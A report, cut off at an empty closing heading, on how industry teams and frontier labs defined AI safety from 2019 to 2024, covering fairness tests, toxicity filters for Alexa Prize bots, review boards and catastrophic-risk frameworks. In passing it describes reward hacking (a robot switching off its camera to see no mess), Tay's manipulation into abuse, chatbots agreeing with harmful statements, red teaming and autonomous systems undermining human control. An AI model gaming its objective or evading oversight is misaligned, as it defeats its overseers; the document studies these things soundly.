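# How applied industry teams and frontier labs defined AI safety, 2019 to 2024

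## The companies, the period and the basic terms

Between 2019 and 2024, technology companies used the phrase "AI safety" for two kinds of work: trying to keep AI products from insulting, misleading or unfairly treating their users, and trying to keep very capable AI systems from causing mass harm. *Responsible AI*, a web page for customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, defines safety as "preventing harmful system output and misuse". In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as any risk that could result in "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or "the severe harm or death of many individuals".

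Read literally, these definitions don't conflict. AWS's wording covers a terrorist who plans a biological attack with a chatbot's help, because that is misuse. *Considerations for addressing the core dimensions of responsible AI for Amazon Bedrock* (2024), an AWS blog post about its service for building on large AI models, adds that safety means steering systems "to prioritize user and societal well-being", which covers almost any harm. If the companies differed, it was in which harms they looked for, and two quotations aren't enough to establish that.

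### Applied teams and frontier labs

An applied team is a research or engineering group whose AI work serves a company's existing products, such as a cloud service, a shop, a voice assistant or a social network. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta (called Facebook until 2021) had many such teams. If Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, answers a child's question with an obscenity, an applied team has to fix it. Under the product-harm view, which fits this work naturally, safety means keeping a deployed product from harming or offending its users and from damaging the company that owns it.

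A frontier lab is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The main frontier labs in this period were OpenAI, founded in 2015; Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021; and DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014 and merged with its Google Brain research group in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind. This report associates frontier labs with the catastrophic-risk view, which holds that safety means above all preventing mass harm from very capable models.

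Several companies belong partly to both groups. Google ran a search engine and an email service and also owned DeepMind. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built OpenAI's models into its own office software and search engine. Meta ran Facebook and Instagram while training Llama, a family of large language models that it let others download. Even Amazon, the clearest example of an applied company, belonged partly to the frontier group by the end of the period. AWS's *Responsible AI for mission-based organizations*, a 2024 blog post, notes that Amazon had recently joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon also trained its own general-purpose models, called Nova, and AWS's *Responsible use* applies to them the same list of duties that AWS recommends to customers.

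Frontier labs also worked on the safety problems that concerned applied teams. OpenAI called its catastrophic-risk framework "just one piece" of an approach that also included work on bias and hallucination (false statements that a model generates as if they were fact). Any contrast between the groups is therefore one of emphasis.

### The vocabulary of harm

How a team defined AI safety depended a good deal on whether its model was predictive or generative. A predictive model takes an input and returns a label or a number, such as whether an email is spam, the likely price of a house or the gender of a face in a photograph. A generative model, such as a chatbot, produces new text, images or sound, and nobody can list everything it might produce. Engineers look for harm in a predictive model by studying the pattern of its mistakes, but a single output from a generative model can do harm on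 its own. AWS says safety applies to every machine learning system but comes up most often with generative ones.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats or serves groups of people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, gave the field its standard example. They tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women, while the highest error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. An overall error rate can hide a gap of that size, so the rate has to be calculated separately for each group. Suppose a company tests its system on photographs of which 90% show lighter-skinned men and 10% show darker-skinned women. With those two error rates, the overall error is 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 34.7%, or about 4.2%, and the company can truthfully advertise nearly 96% accuracy.

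Toxicity is rude, hateful, sexual or otherwise offensive content. Teams usually measure it with a classifier, a predictive model trained on human-labelled examples to score how offensive a passage looks. Someone then has to choose a cut-off score for blocking text. A strict cut-off blocks harmless jokes and medical questions, while a lax one lets slurs through. A guardrail is a filter or rule around a model that blocks or changes unwanted inputs and outputs. AWS sells one under that name, and customers can adjust its thresholds for hate speech and insults.

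Brand harm is the damage that an AI product's behaviour does to its owner's reputation or to customers' trust. It often accompanies harm to users, but either can occur without the other. If a parcel company's chatbot writes a rude poem about the company, the company may get bad press even though no customer was hurt. A lending model that turns down qualified applicants can hurt thousands of people without damaging the lender's reputation if nobody notices.

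The frontier labs' terms concern larger harms. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend, so any resulting harm may be one that nobody wanted. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. A frontier safety framework is the published policy that ties such thresholds to tests and safeguards. Anthropic released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

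Applied teams and frontier labs shared some techniques, including red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses before others do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe the red teamer as playing an ill-intentioned user of the model. A red teamer on an applied team might try to get a slur from a shopping assistant, while one at a frontier lab might ask a general-purpose model for help with a nerve agent.

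Training from human feedback is just as adaptable. People compare a model's answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model so that its answers earn high predicted scores. The method is useful because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out, judging an answer to a complex request is easier than writing a good one. But it doesn't include a definition of safety. Raters who mark down insults make the model politer, and raters who mark down instructions for making explosives train it to refuse to give them.

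### Turning "safety" into something a team can do

Operationalising a word such as "safety" means turning it into something a team can act on. This requires a definition, a test, a pass mark and a person who decides.

A company that wants a safe customer-service chatbot might define "safe" as not insulting customers. It might test the chatbot with a thousand hostile prompts, score the replies with a toxicity classifier, and set a pass mark of at most two offensive replies. Somebody, such as the head of product, then needs the authority to delay the launch if the chatbot produces three. If the company never sets a pass mark, or nobody has the authority to stop the launch, the chatbot can launch whatever its score.

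On paper, OpenAI's framework had all four parts. It defined catastrophic risk, planned evaluations in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and allowed deployment only of models whose risk scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. It also made OpenAI's leadership the decision-maker and gave the board of directors the power to overrule leadership's decisions (OpenAI, 2023). The definition was the weak spot, since "many individuals" could mean fifty or fifty million. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* was more specific, referring to "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or the same scale of economic damage as before.

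AWS instead gives customers a definition and the means of testing (toxicity is one of the measures in its model evaluation service) and leaves much of the rest to them. It tells them, "Your task is making deliberate design choices for your specific use case." A bank and a games studio can therefore use the same guardrail with different cut-offs. This is reasonable for a supplier of general tools, but it means that no single pass mark exists for all the products customers build on AWS, so an outsider who wants to know how safe those products are has to ask each customer.

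### An item on a list, or the name of the field

The companies also differ in how broadly they use the word "safety". AWS lists it as one of eight headings under responsible AI, the corporate umbrella term for fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related duties in building and using AI. Others have used "AI safety" as the name for the whole field. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, a survey of the research literature, make AI ethics and AI policy branches of AI safety and put fairness and privacy under its technical branch. A study of biased face recognition can therefore be classed alongside safety in one scheme and as part of it in another.

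*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the concerns of AI safety research back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that an AI far more intelligent than people could wipe out humanity. It credits a paper by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley with turning those concerns into a technical research programme. That paper also did much to establish "AI safety" as the name of the field. Two of the six, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic.

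Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents. An accident, in their sense, happens when a designer has some task in mind and the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". They sorted accidents by where the design process went wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route to the mess (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own camera so that it sees no mess at all (reward hacking).
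- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, and it can't ask a person about every object. This is the problem of scalable oversight.
- The objective may be right and the learning may still go wrong. The robot tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (a failure of safe exploration), or it brings habits from a factory floor into an office (distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in training and in use).

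Reward hacking is a small-scale form of misalignment, since the robot pursues the objective it has rather than the one its designer meant. But the paper is much less apocalyptic than its intellectual origins might suggest. Amodei and colleagues thought that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that talk of extreme scenarios tended to lack precision. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems".

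*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* doesn't fall neatly on one side of the later divide between applied teams and frontier labs. One of its examples of distributional shift is a language model that produces offensive text while wrongly confident that the text is fine, which is clearly an applied team's problem. The paper mentions fairness, privacy and deliberate abuse only near the end, as related problems that other people were studying, whereas the catastrophic-risk view of the 2020s makes deliberate misuse central. The frontier labs inherited the paper's agenda and added to it. Raji and Dobbe thought it needed a different kind of addition. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they match three of the original problems to real cases and look for what is missed by describing failures as accidents, in particular the social setting in which people build and use a system.

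The habit of listing safety among other duties developed around 2018, alongside research on fairness. Buolamwini and Gebru presented their study that year at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. *The Future Computed* (Smith and Shum, 2018) set out six principles for Microsoft, including fairness and "reliability and safety". By April, Microsoft was forming an internal committee to help apply them to its products (*AI is built on trust*, 2018). In June, Google announced seven principles, with avoiding unfair bias second and "Be built and tested for safety" third.

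The safety entries in these early lists hardly dealt with offensive output. Google promised to avoid "unintended results that create risks of harm" and to follow "best practices in AI safety research", which resembles the accident research of 2016. Microsoft's *What is Responsible AI* explains reliability and safety as developing systems in keeping with their design so that they avoid harm. Neither entry mentions hate speech or insults. By 2024, AWS was defining safety by harmful output and misuse, and selling filters for toxic text. The most likely explanation for the change is the arrival of chatbots. Companies had little reason to worry about offensive output when most of their products only sorted and scored.

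### Dates, 2019 to 2024

- February 2019: GPT-2 (OpenAI)
- May 2020: GPT-3 (OpenAI)
- 2021: Anthropic
- November 2022: ChatGPT (OpenAI)
- February 2023: Bing chat (Microsoft); Llama (Meta)
- March 2023: GPT-4 (OpenAI); Claude (Anthropic)
- April 2023: Google DeepMind; Amazon Bedrock
- July 2023: White House voluntary commitments; Frontier Model Forum
- September 2023: Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic)
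- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park
- December 2023: Gemini (Google); Preparedness Framework (OpenAI)
- May 2024: Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind)
- December 2024: Nova (Amazon)

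## The applied teams' view: safety as one part of responsible AI

The case for the product-harm view starts with harms that have already happened. In March 2020, academic researchers reported that speech-to-text products across the technology industry made nearly twice as many errors with some Black speakers as with white ones. Microsoft sold such a product. In the blog post *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly*, Microsoft (2022) concedes that its pre-release tests "had not accounted satisfactorily" for the variety in people's speech. The company brought in a sociolinguist and began collecting more recordings, but it gives no figure for how much the gap then narrowed.

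Engineers can measure and reduce a harm like this. The people it affects are customers, and some of them complain. Anyone with recordings and correct transcripts can calculate the word error rate (roughly, the share of words a system gets wrong) for each group of speakers, and can keep improving the system until the rates are close. There is also little doubt about who is responsible. In *Responsible AI in the wild* (2023), Aaron Roth and Michael Kearns, computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who also work with AWS, call developers "certainly the first line" of defence. AWS gives its customers a commercial reason to care about fairness, telling them that when an AI system deals with the public, "those interactions reflect your brand values". An applied team can use that argument with managers who have no interest in the theory of fairness.

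### The risks Kearns lists, and those he leaves out

Kearns's essay for Amazon's research website, *Responsible AI in the generative era* (2023), describes the applied teams' agenda in the year after ChatGPT came out. Two of his concerns, fairness and privacy, predate generative models, but he thinks these models make both harder to handle. His example of an older privacy leak is a lending model that predicts with 100% confidence that a certain borrower will default, probably because that borrower's record was in its training data. A language model's leaks can be less obvious. For example, when a programmer asks for code, the model may reproduce somebody else's with the variable names changed to match the programmer's own.

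The other five concerns are ones that he thinks narrow predictive models don't raise:

- toxicity, where he worries about the line between restricting offensive content and censorship
- hallucination, such as a list of plausible papers by Michael Kearns that Michael Kearns never wrote
- intellectual property, such as a picture of a skateboarding cat in the style of Andy Warhol
- plagiarism and cheating
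- disruption of work

Most of these have a technical remedy. To detect cheating, for instance, a developer could secretly divide the likely next words into a green half and a red half at every step, and let the model choose only green words. A person who doesn't know the division has a (½)¹⁰ chance, or about one in a thousand, of writing ten green words in a row, so a long all-green passage almost certainly came from the model. Kearns sees no obvious technical defence against the disruption of work.

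Kearns doesn't discuss weapons, large cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developers' control, and cheating is the only deliberate misuse he covers at length. He also hardly uses the word "safety". He calls the essay a partial survey, so these omissions don't prove that he thought catastrophic risks weren't real. But he was writing on Amazon's behalf about the "legitimate fears" that generative AI had raised, and he evidently saw no need to explain why catastrophic risks weren't among them.

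### A fairness test with a pass mark

Kearns uses a test for bias in consumer lending to show how a risk should be handled. The lender has a model that predicts who will repay a loan. Its false-rejection rate is the share of creditworthy applicants it wrongly predicts will default. Kearns suggests that the rates for men and women should be within about 1% of each other, interpreted in the example below as one percentage point.

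All the numbers in this example are invented. A lender tests its model on the records of 2,000 past borrowers. Of these, 1,000 men and 600 women repaid, and 200 men and 200 women defaulted.

| | First model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid but whom the model rejects (of 1,000) | 80 (8.0%) | 85 (8.5%) |
| Women who repaid but whom the model rejects (of 600) | 72 (12.0%) | 54 (9.0%) |
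| Gap between the two rates | 4.0 points | 0.5 points |
| Defaulters whom the model approves (of 400) | 100 | 125 |
| All errors (of 2,000) | 252 (12.6%) | 264 (13.2%) |

The engineers trained the first model only to minimize errors, and it fails the test by three points. They retrain it to minimize errors while keeping the gap to no more than one point. The retrained model passes and turns away 13 fewer good borrowers, but it approves 25 more people who will default. Someone at the lender has to decide whether that trade is worth making.

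This test is about as clean as a safety or fairness test gets, but it still has weaknesses. With groups this small, chance could move the measured gap by nearly three points in either direction (at the usual 95% confidence level), so a result of half a point is weak evidence that the true gap is below one. To bring the margin down to half a point, the lender would need the records of more than 50,000 people who repaid. The lender also has repayment records only for people it lent to, so a woman it wrongly turned away five years ago isn't in the data.

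Lenders also have more than one reasonable test to choose from. Microsoft (2022), in version 2 of its Responsible AI Standard, the rules that its own product teams follow, tells teams that build lending systems to set a maximum difference in the rates at which groups receive loans. Kearns's limit applies to errors instead of approvals. Suppose that the 125 defaulters whom the retrained model approves are 65 men and 60 women. It then approves 980 of 1,200 men (82%) and 606 of 800 women (76%). The model passed Kearns's test but would fail a one-point limit on the difference in approval rates, because a larger share of the women in this sample defaulted. More data won't settle which test is right, so the lender has to choose. Microsoft advises its own teams to consult a lawyer about such trade-offs.

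### Why the test fails for open-ended text

Kearns then tries to do the same for a language model. He imagines a prompt in which a Dr Hanson studies a patient's chart, and asks whether the model should continue with "he" and "she" equally often. The lending method works so far, because a developer can generate a thousand continuations, count the pronouns and set a tolerance for the difference.

But the same question arises for nurses, firefighters, accountants, pilots and carpenters, and a model that scores well for doctors may not score well for nurses. It is also unclear when the rule should apply. The text might already mention Dr Hanson's beard, and a sentence about a player in the Women's National Basketball Association shouldn't produce "he" half the time. Differences in tone are harder to measure than pronouns. A model might write about women very slightly less enthusiastically than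 about men, and Kearns points out that the tools of the time for scoring sentiment were built for much coarser jobs, such as telling good business news from bad.

The lending test works because every case has the same form and a right answer, which is whether the borrower repaid. Open-ended text has neither, so Kearns suggests waiting for narrower uses. A bank that wants to use a language model in lending can test it for lending. A marketing firm that uses one to simulate a focus group may want to keep the link between gender and taste in products, because it is paying to learn about that link. He argues that the more specific the goal, the easier it is to choose sensibly. This is good advice for a company that builds on AWS, but it helps much less with a general assistant like ChatGPT, which people use for nearly everything.

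Microsoft had run into the same difficulty by June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Its standard has three fairness goals. The first two cover quality of service, such as whether speech recognition works equally well for everyone, and the allocation of things like loans and jobs. Teams must write down a numerical limit on the difference between groups for both. The third covers stereotyping and demeaning output. Teams must evaluate the system for these problems, try to improve it and tell customers about the risks, but they have no numerical limit to meet. Microsoft recommends that teams mitigate these risks where they can, and acknowledges that the techniques for doing so are less advanced.

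### What product teams needed

Companies did less of this measuring than the case for the product-harm view would suggest, at least at the start of the period. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) reported interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten large companies, followed by a survey of 267 people who worked on machine learning products. Only 21% of the survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, and 36% said it gave none at all. Of the roughly 70 respondents who were asked about fairness metrics, 23% said it was very or completely accurate that their team had any.

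Many teams learned of their failures from the public. A software engineer working on image classification told Holstein and colleagues that a team releases its model and then finds out about fairness problems "if someone raises hell online". About half of the survey respondents said it was at least very accurate that their teams, despite running user studies, often found serious problems only after deployment. Interviewees said that in security, by contrast, their teams looked for problems in advance.

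What the practitioners asked for was mostly unglamorous:

- **Help with data.** Academic work on fairness usually took the training data as given and adjusted the algorithm. Product teams tended to go back to the data. Among respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more of it, often without knowing how much would be enough. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring needed examples of high-scoring essays by African American students and had no cheap way to find them.
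- **Ways to test without knowing who the users are.** A fairness test like the lender's needs to know which applicants are women. Many teams had no such information, and schools in particular often can't share it. One team that worked on hiring software built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, found it buggy and decided against using it.
- **Warning of side effects.** A search team tried to change the results for "CEO", which were mostly pictures of white men, and learned that many users regarded this as manipulation.

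Some fixes were simple. One image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so its team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", which made the captions fairer but less specific.

Holstein and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts and by approaching teams whose products had already received bad press, and they warn that these people may be unusually motivated. If so, the typical team was probably doing less than those interviewed. Many contacts declined to take part, partly for fear that their company's name would reach the newspapers, so concern about brand harm could discourage teams from talking about fairness as well as motivate them to work on it.

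Roth and Kearns faced the shortage of demographic data at AWS from 2020 onwards. Speech recordings aren't labeled by race, and Roth and Kearns doubt that guessing race from a voice is a good idea. AWS instead gathered recordings from speakers with many accents and compared word error rates across accents, adding some data from speakers who had reported their own race and gender. The company still couldn't foresee every use. Roth and Kearns imagine a hospital floor where new equipment hums at a pitch that might raise the error rate for some accents more than others.

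In consumer products, a company can occasionally market a fix for skin-tone bias as a product improvement. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company worked with photographers, cinematographers and directors on Real Tone, a feature that helps Pixel phones and Google Photos show a wider range of skin tones accurately. Google launched it as a camera improvement. A less comfortable example in the same update is DermAssist, a tool that helps people understand skin conditions. Google launched it that year while acknowledging that it needed to do more work on the tool's performance on the darkest and lightest skin.

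### Where the frameworks put safety

The companies disagree on whether fairness work counts as safety. IBM's *What is AI safety?*, an explainer by a staff writer and a staff editor, lists bias detection and mitigation first among AI safety measures. AWS treats fairness and safety as separate, so the lending test above would be safety work at IBM and fairness work at AWS.

The table compares IBM's account with the AWS and Microsoft frameworks and with both versions of Google's principles. The shorter *Our AI Principles* replaced the 2018 list in February 2025.

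| Framework | Where safety sits | What it covers | Who can stop a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | One of eight headings, beside fairness | Harmful output and misuse | The customer, for products built on AWS |
| Google, 2018 | Third of seven principles, after unfair bias | Unintended results that create risks of harm | Review committees, then a council of executives |
| Google, 2025 | Within one of three principles, along with bias and privacy | Research, testing, monitoring and safeguards against harmful outcomes | One forum for models, expert reviews for products |
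| Microsoft, 2022 | Paired with reliability, beside fairness | Acceptable error rates, failures and monitoring | Named reviewers, and a central office in sensitive cases |
| IBM | The name of the whole subject | Bias, privacy, misuse, cybersecurity, loss of control and existential risk | Not stated |

AWS added safety to its responsible AI list fairly recently. An earlier version, from after the start of the generative AI boom, had six headings, including fairness but not safety. AWS tells customers that safety means keeping a system within a defined use that matches the organisation's "risk tolerance and values". Its example is a program that recommends trades and needs guardrails against suggestions that would break financial rules. Such suggestions could get the firm into trouble with its regulator, even though they wouldn't insult or hurt anyone.

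Microsoft's idea of safety is closer to engineering reliability. Teams must state what error rate is acceptable and under what conditions, list the failures they can predict, and write down how long it would take to switch a feature off everywhere. Microsoft's standard puts output that demeans a group of people under fairness, so a racial slur from a shopping assistant would be a fairness problem there, while AWS would count it as harmful output and therefore a safety problem. Comparisons of how many "safety" papers or staff companies have will therefore partly reflect differences in how they classify problems.

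Of the five, only IBM's explainer names existential risk, and it also covers loss of control. But it is an introduction for customers and doesn't bind anyone at IBM. The other companies did consider grave harms, often under headings other than safety. Google's 2018 principles came with a list of applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". Google kept this list separate from its principle on safety.

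In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance (Bloomberg Law, *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles*, 2025; Fortune, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, 2025). In announcing the new principles, Google discussed global competition and the need for companies and democracies to work together to support national security, but didn't mention weapons. In the same post, it published an update to its Frontier Safety Framework that extended its precautions to the danger that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control.

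Microsoft also has a separate document for the largest risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets capability thresholds in areas including chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and loss of control.

### Who can stop a launch

Principles matter more if somebody can hold back a product that breaks them. Of the companies compared here, Google had the most detailed arrangements for this. By 2021 it had specialists inside product teams, review committees above them, and at the top the Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives. In Google's cloud business, one committee of four senior executives reviewed custom projects for customers, and all four had to agree.

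These bodies turned down some business. In 2018 the executive council backed a proposal not to sell general-purpose face recognition until Google had worked through the technical and policy questions. In 2019 a cloud committee considered products for judging people's creditworthiness and concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, they could have unequal effects by gender and race. The committee confirmed the decision in 2020, and Google then also stopped developing custom systems of this kind for customers. In 2021 the executive council reviewed large language models. It let research continue "cautiously" and ruled that Google should launch no such model without a full review. This account is Google's own and focuses on cases where the system worked, but a company that gives up revenue over a fairness finding is doing more than protecting its reputation.

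Microsoft's reviewers have a say even earlier, since they must approve a written assessment of a system's likely effects before development starts. The rules are less strict once a system is finished, and missing a target doesn't necessarily stop the product. If a fairness gap remains, the team can record "justifiable factors" that explain it and tell customers about it. In what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, if a system can't meet the release criteria, the company's Office of Responsible AI reviews the results and decides how to proceed, and the criteria may change.

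In 2022 Microsoft began withdrawing features of its face analysis service that claimed to read people's emotions, partly because scientists don't agree on what an emotion is. It also withdrew features that guessed age and gender. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested gender classifiers of this kind four years earlier. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses and nearly 2,500 of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, but these totals don't show how often reviewers said no.

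Microsoft is firmer about catastrophic risks. In a submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, it promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a frontier risk it can't sufficiently reduce. Its 2022 standard has no equivalent rule for a speech recogniser that works badly for some users.

According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a review forum at Google DeepMind now approves new models for launch, while the many products built on them go through central expert reviews and other forums.

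It is harder to tell who at Amazon can halt a release. In Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI*, Claire O'Brien Rajkumar, who leads policy on responsible AI, says her team maps the possible harms of a planned model against the company's eight headings, writes rules for the model and checks its output. The article doesn't identify anyone with the authority to halt a release, but it shows how far the agenda has grown since Kearns's essay. Rahul Gupta learned the work on Alexa and now leads responsible AI for Amazon's general-purpose models. Tong Wang, a scientist in the same organisation, tests whether those models could help non-experts carry out chemical, biological or nuclear attacks. If a model scores too high, Amazon asks outside specialists to examine it.

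## How applied teams tested for offensive output and brand harm

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later. Tay's replies depended partly on what people had said to it, so some users sent it abusive messages, and it soon began posting abuse itself. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) quotes the apology for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, published two days after the launch. Tay's behavior was an accident in roughly the sense that Amodei and colleagues used the word later that year, although deliberate misuse caused it.

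People who built chatbots cited Tay for years. Khatri, Hedayatnia and colleagues at Amazon used it in *Detecting Offensive Content in Open-domain Conversations using Two Stage Semi-supervision* (2018) to explain why conversational systems need content moderation. In 2021, a group led from Facebook named a class of chatbot failure after Tay.

### Brand safety

Companies that depended on advertising already used "safety" in another sense. *From brand safety to suitability* (Griffin, 2023) defines brand safety as keeping a company's adverts away from content that could damage its brand. This became urgent in March 2017, when adverts appeared next to extremist videos on YouTube and more than 250 advertisers joined a boycott, according to MarTech's *Timeline*. AT&T, the American phone company, was one of those that stopped buying YouTube adverts. Its chief brand officer, Fiona Carter, told Digiday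 that brand safety "has and will always be paramount to AT&T".

YouTube responded with settings that let advertisers choose how much risk to accept, and the advertising industry later agreed on a "brand safety floor", a list of content that no advert should appear beside. Meta tells advertisers that Facebook's content rules match or exceed this floor. Google's *Connect with audiences on safe, relevant content* tells them that YouTube's advertising space is "safe by design". A video can be unsafe in this sense without endangering anybody. Griffin quotes a YouTube policy under which any video that discusses terrorism, or sensitive current events such as war, counts as unsafe and loses its adverts, however responsible the discussion.

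These documents explicitly give reputation as the reason, as AWS did in its case for fairness. The early chatbot papers give other reasons: Amazon's researchers cited customer experience, and Google's cited human values and the company's AI principles. Google and Meta already used a vocabulary of safe and unsafe content before they released general chatbots to the public, and some of that vocabulary probably carried over. But Griffin writes about social media, and a shared vocabulary is weak evidence that anyone built a chatbot filter to protect a brand.

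### Amazon's filter for the Alexa Prize

*Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) describes the first Alexa Prize, a 2017 contest in which university teams built "socialbots" that could chat about sport, politics or films. When a customer said "Alexa, let's chat", Amazon connected them to one of 15 bots without revealing which. Customers spent more than 40,000 hours talking to the bots, some of which had learned from internet text full of profanity.

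Amazon monitored the bots' replies with a blocklist, a list of forbidden words. If a bot said something offensive, Amazon switched it off for at least six hours and told the team to fix it. Amazon also set what Ram and colleagues call "proactive guardrails" on topics, so that if a customer brought up sex, the bot would suggest talking about something else. The stated purpose was a "positive customer experience".

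A blocklist misses a lot. Khatri and colleagues point out that people can misspell a swear word, insult someone in perfectly clean language, or say something that is offensive only because of last week's news. For the second contest, in 2018, Amazon therefore built a classifier. The difficulty was finding enough examples to train it on, and Amazon's researchers got around this in four steps:

1. They took a blocklist of about 800 words and ranked more than 5,000 discussion forums on the website Reddit by how often those words appeared. In the worst forum they made up 9.7% of all the text.
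2. They trained a first classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments that people had already labelled as toxic or not, in a public competition that Google had helped to launch.
3. They ran this classifier over the Reddit comments. From the worst forums they kept 7 million comments to which it gave more than an 80% chance of being offensive, plus 3 million that contained a blocklisted word. From the cleanest forums they kept 10 million comments that scored below 30% and contained no blocklisted word.
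4. They trained a new classifier on these 20 million comments, half of them marked offensive and half inoffensive.

The blocklist and the first classifier labelled all 20 million comments without anyone reading them, a technique known as self-training. The new classifier could in principle have just learned their mistakes, so Khatri and colleagues tested it on 5,929 hand-labelled utterances from a chatbot contest.

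| Filter | Offensive utterances caught | Flagged utterances that were offensive | Harmless utterances flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | 24.6% | 99.4% | 0.1% |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia comments | 41.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Classifier trained on 20 million Reddit comments | 92.0% | 90.1% | 3.0% |

The blocklist was almost never wrong when it flagged something, but it missed three-quarters of the offensive utterances. The final classifier missed only 8% of them, but wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones. It caught "why don't you get a life you sicko", which the other two filters missed. None of the filters caught "You've done so well for someone with your education level."

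The final classifier also flagged political statements. Khatri and colleagues were pleased that it caught claims of the form "X is the capital of Y", where the names (which they removed) made the claim contentious. Amazon called all of this "sensitive content", a category much broader than abuse. One university team went further with its bot Eve, described in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). Eve had a separate list of words that might offend some people but not others, and would discuss those subjects only if the user agreed.

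Amazon had a practical reason to filter this broadly. Before the third contest, it explained that the student teams often took their bots' lines from internet forums. A bot could therefore repeat a stranger's opinion about a disputed capital city to a customer, and the opinion would come through Amazon's device no matter who first wrote it.

### Three ways for a chatbot to do harm

Filters like Amazon's mostly judge one utterance at a time. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, argue that some of the worst things a chatbot can say look harmless in isolation. The group, from Facebook AI Research and several universities, sorted failures into three kinds:

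- **The instigator, or Tay, effect.** The bot itself says something harmful. Tay's hatred of feminists is one example. A milder one is a bot that read out a newspaper story declaring Santa Claus "definitely dead", which is a problem only if a child is listening.
- **The yea-sayer, or ELIZA, effect.** The bot goes along with something harmful that the user has said. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, turned people's own statements back on them and seemed to understand. When researchers told Zo, the chatbot with which Microsoft replaced Tay, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(".
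- **The impostor effect.** The bot gives dangerous advice in a situation that calls for an expert. In one test, a person told Apple's assistant Siri that they were taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, and asked how many drinks they could have that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m. The person concluded that it was fine to drink until ten. The researchers who ran the test judged that the misunderstanding could have killed someone.

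"I agree with you!" is offensive when the user has just said something vile, so a filter has to check both turns to catch it. Cleaner training data doesn't solve this. Dinan and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained on filtered conversations produced less offensive text of its own but still responded badly to abuse. They thought that only a better understanding of language would fix the yea-sayer and impostor effects. In the meantime, the best method in a 2020 comparison they describe used a classifier to check both sides of the conversation and replaced the bot's answer with a stock reply if either turned offensive.

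Siri's answer was polite and no toxicity classifier would have objected to it, so the research teams at consumer companies were thinking about more than rude words. Dinan and colleagues call safety "ill-defined" because what counts as safe language varies between cultures and changes over time. They offer developers quick checks that can reveal problems but can't prove there are none. Their scheme covers only conversations with ordinary users. They treat biased performance across groups and leaks of personal data as outside their main scope, and none of their three categories covers a user who wants the bot's help to hurt other people.

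### LaMDA's rules and scores

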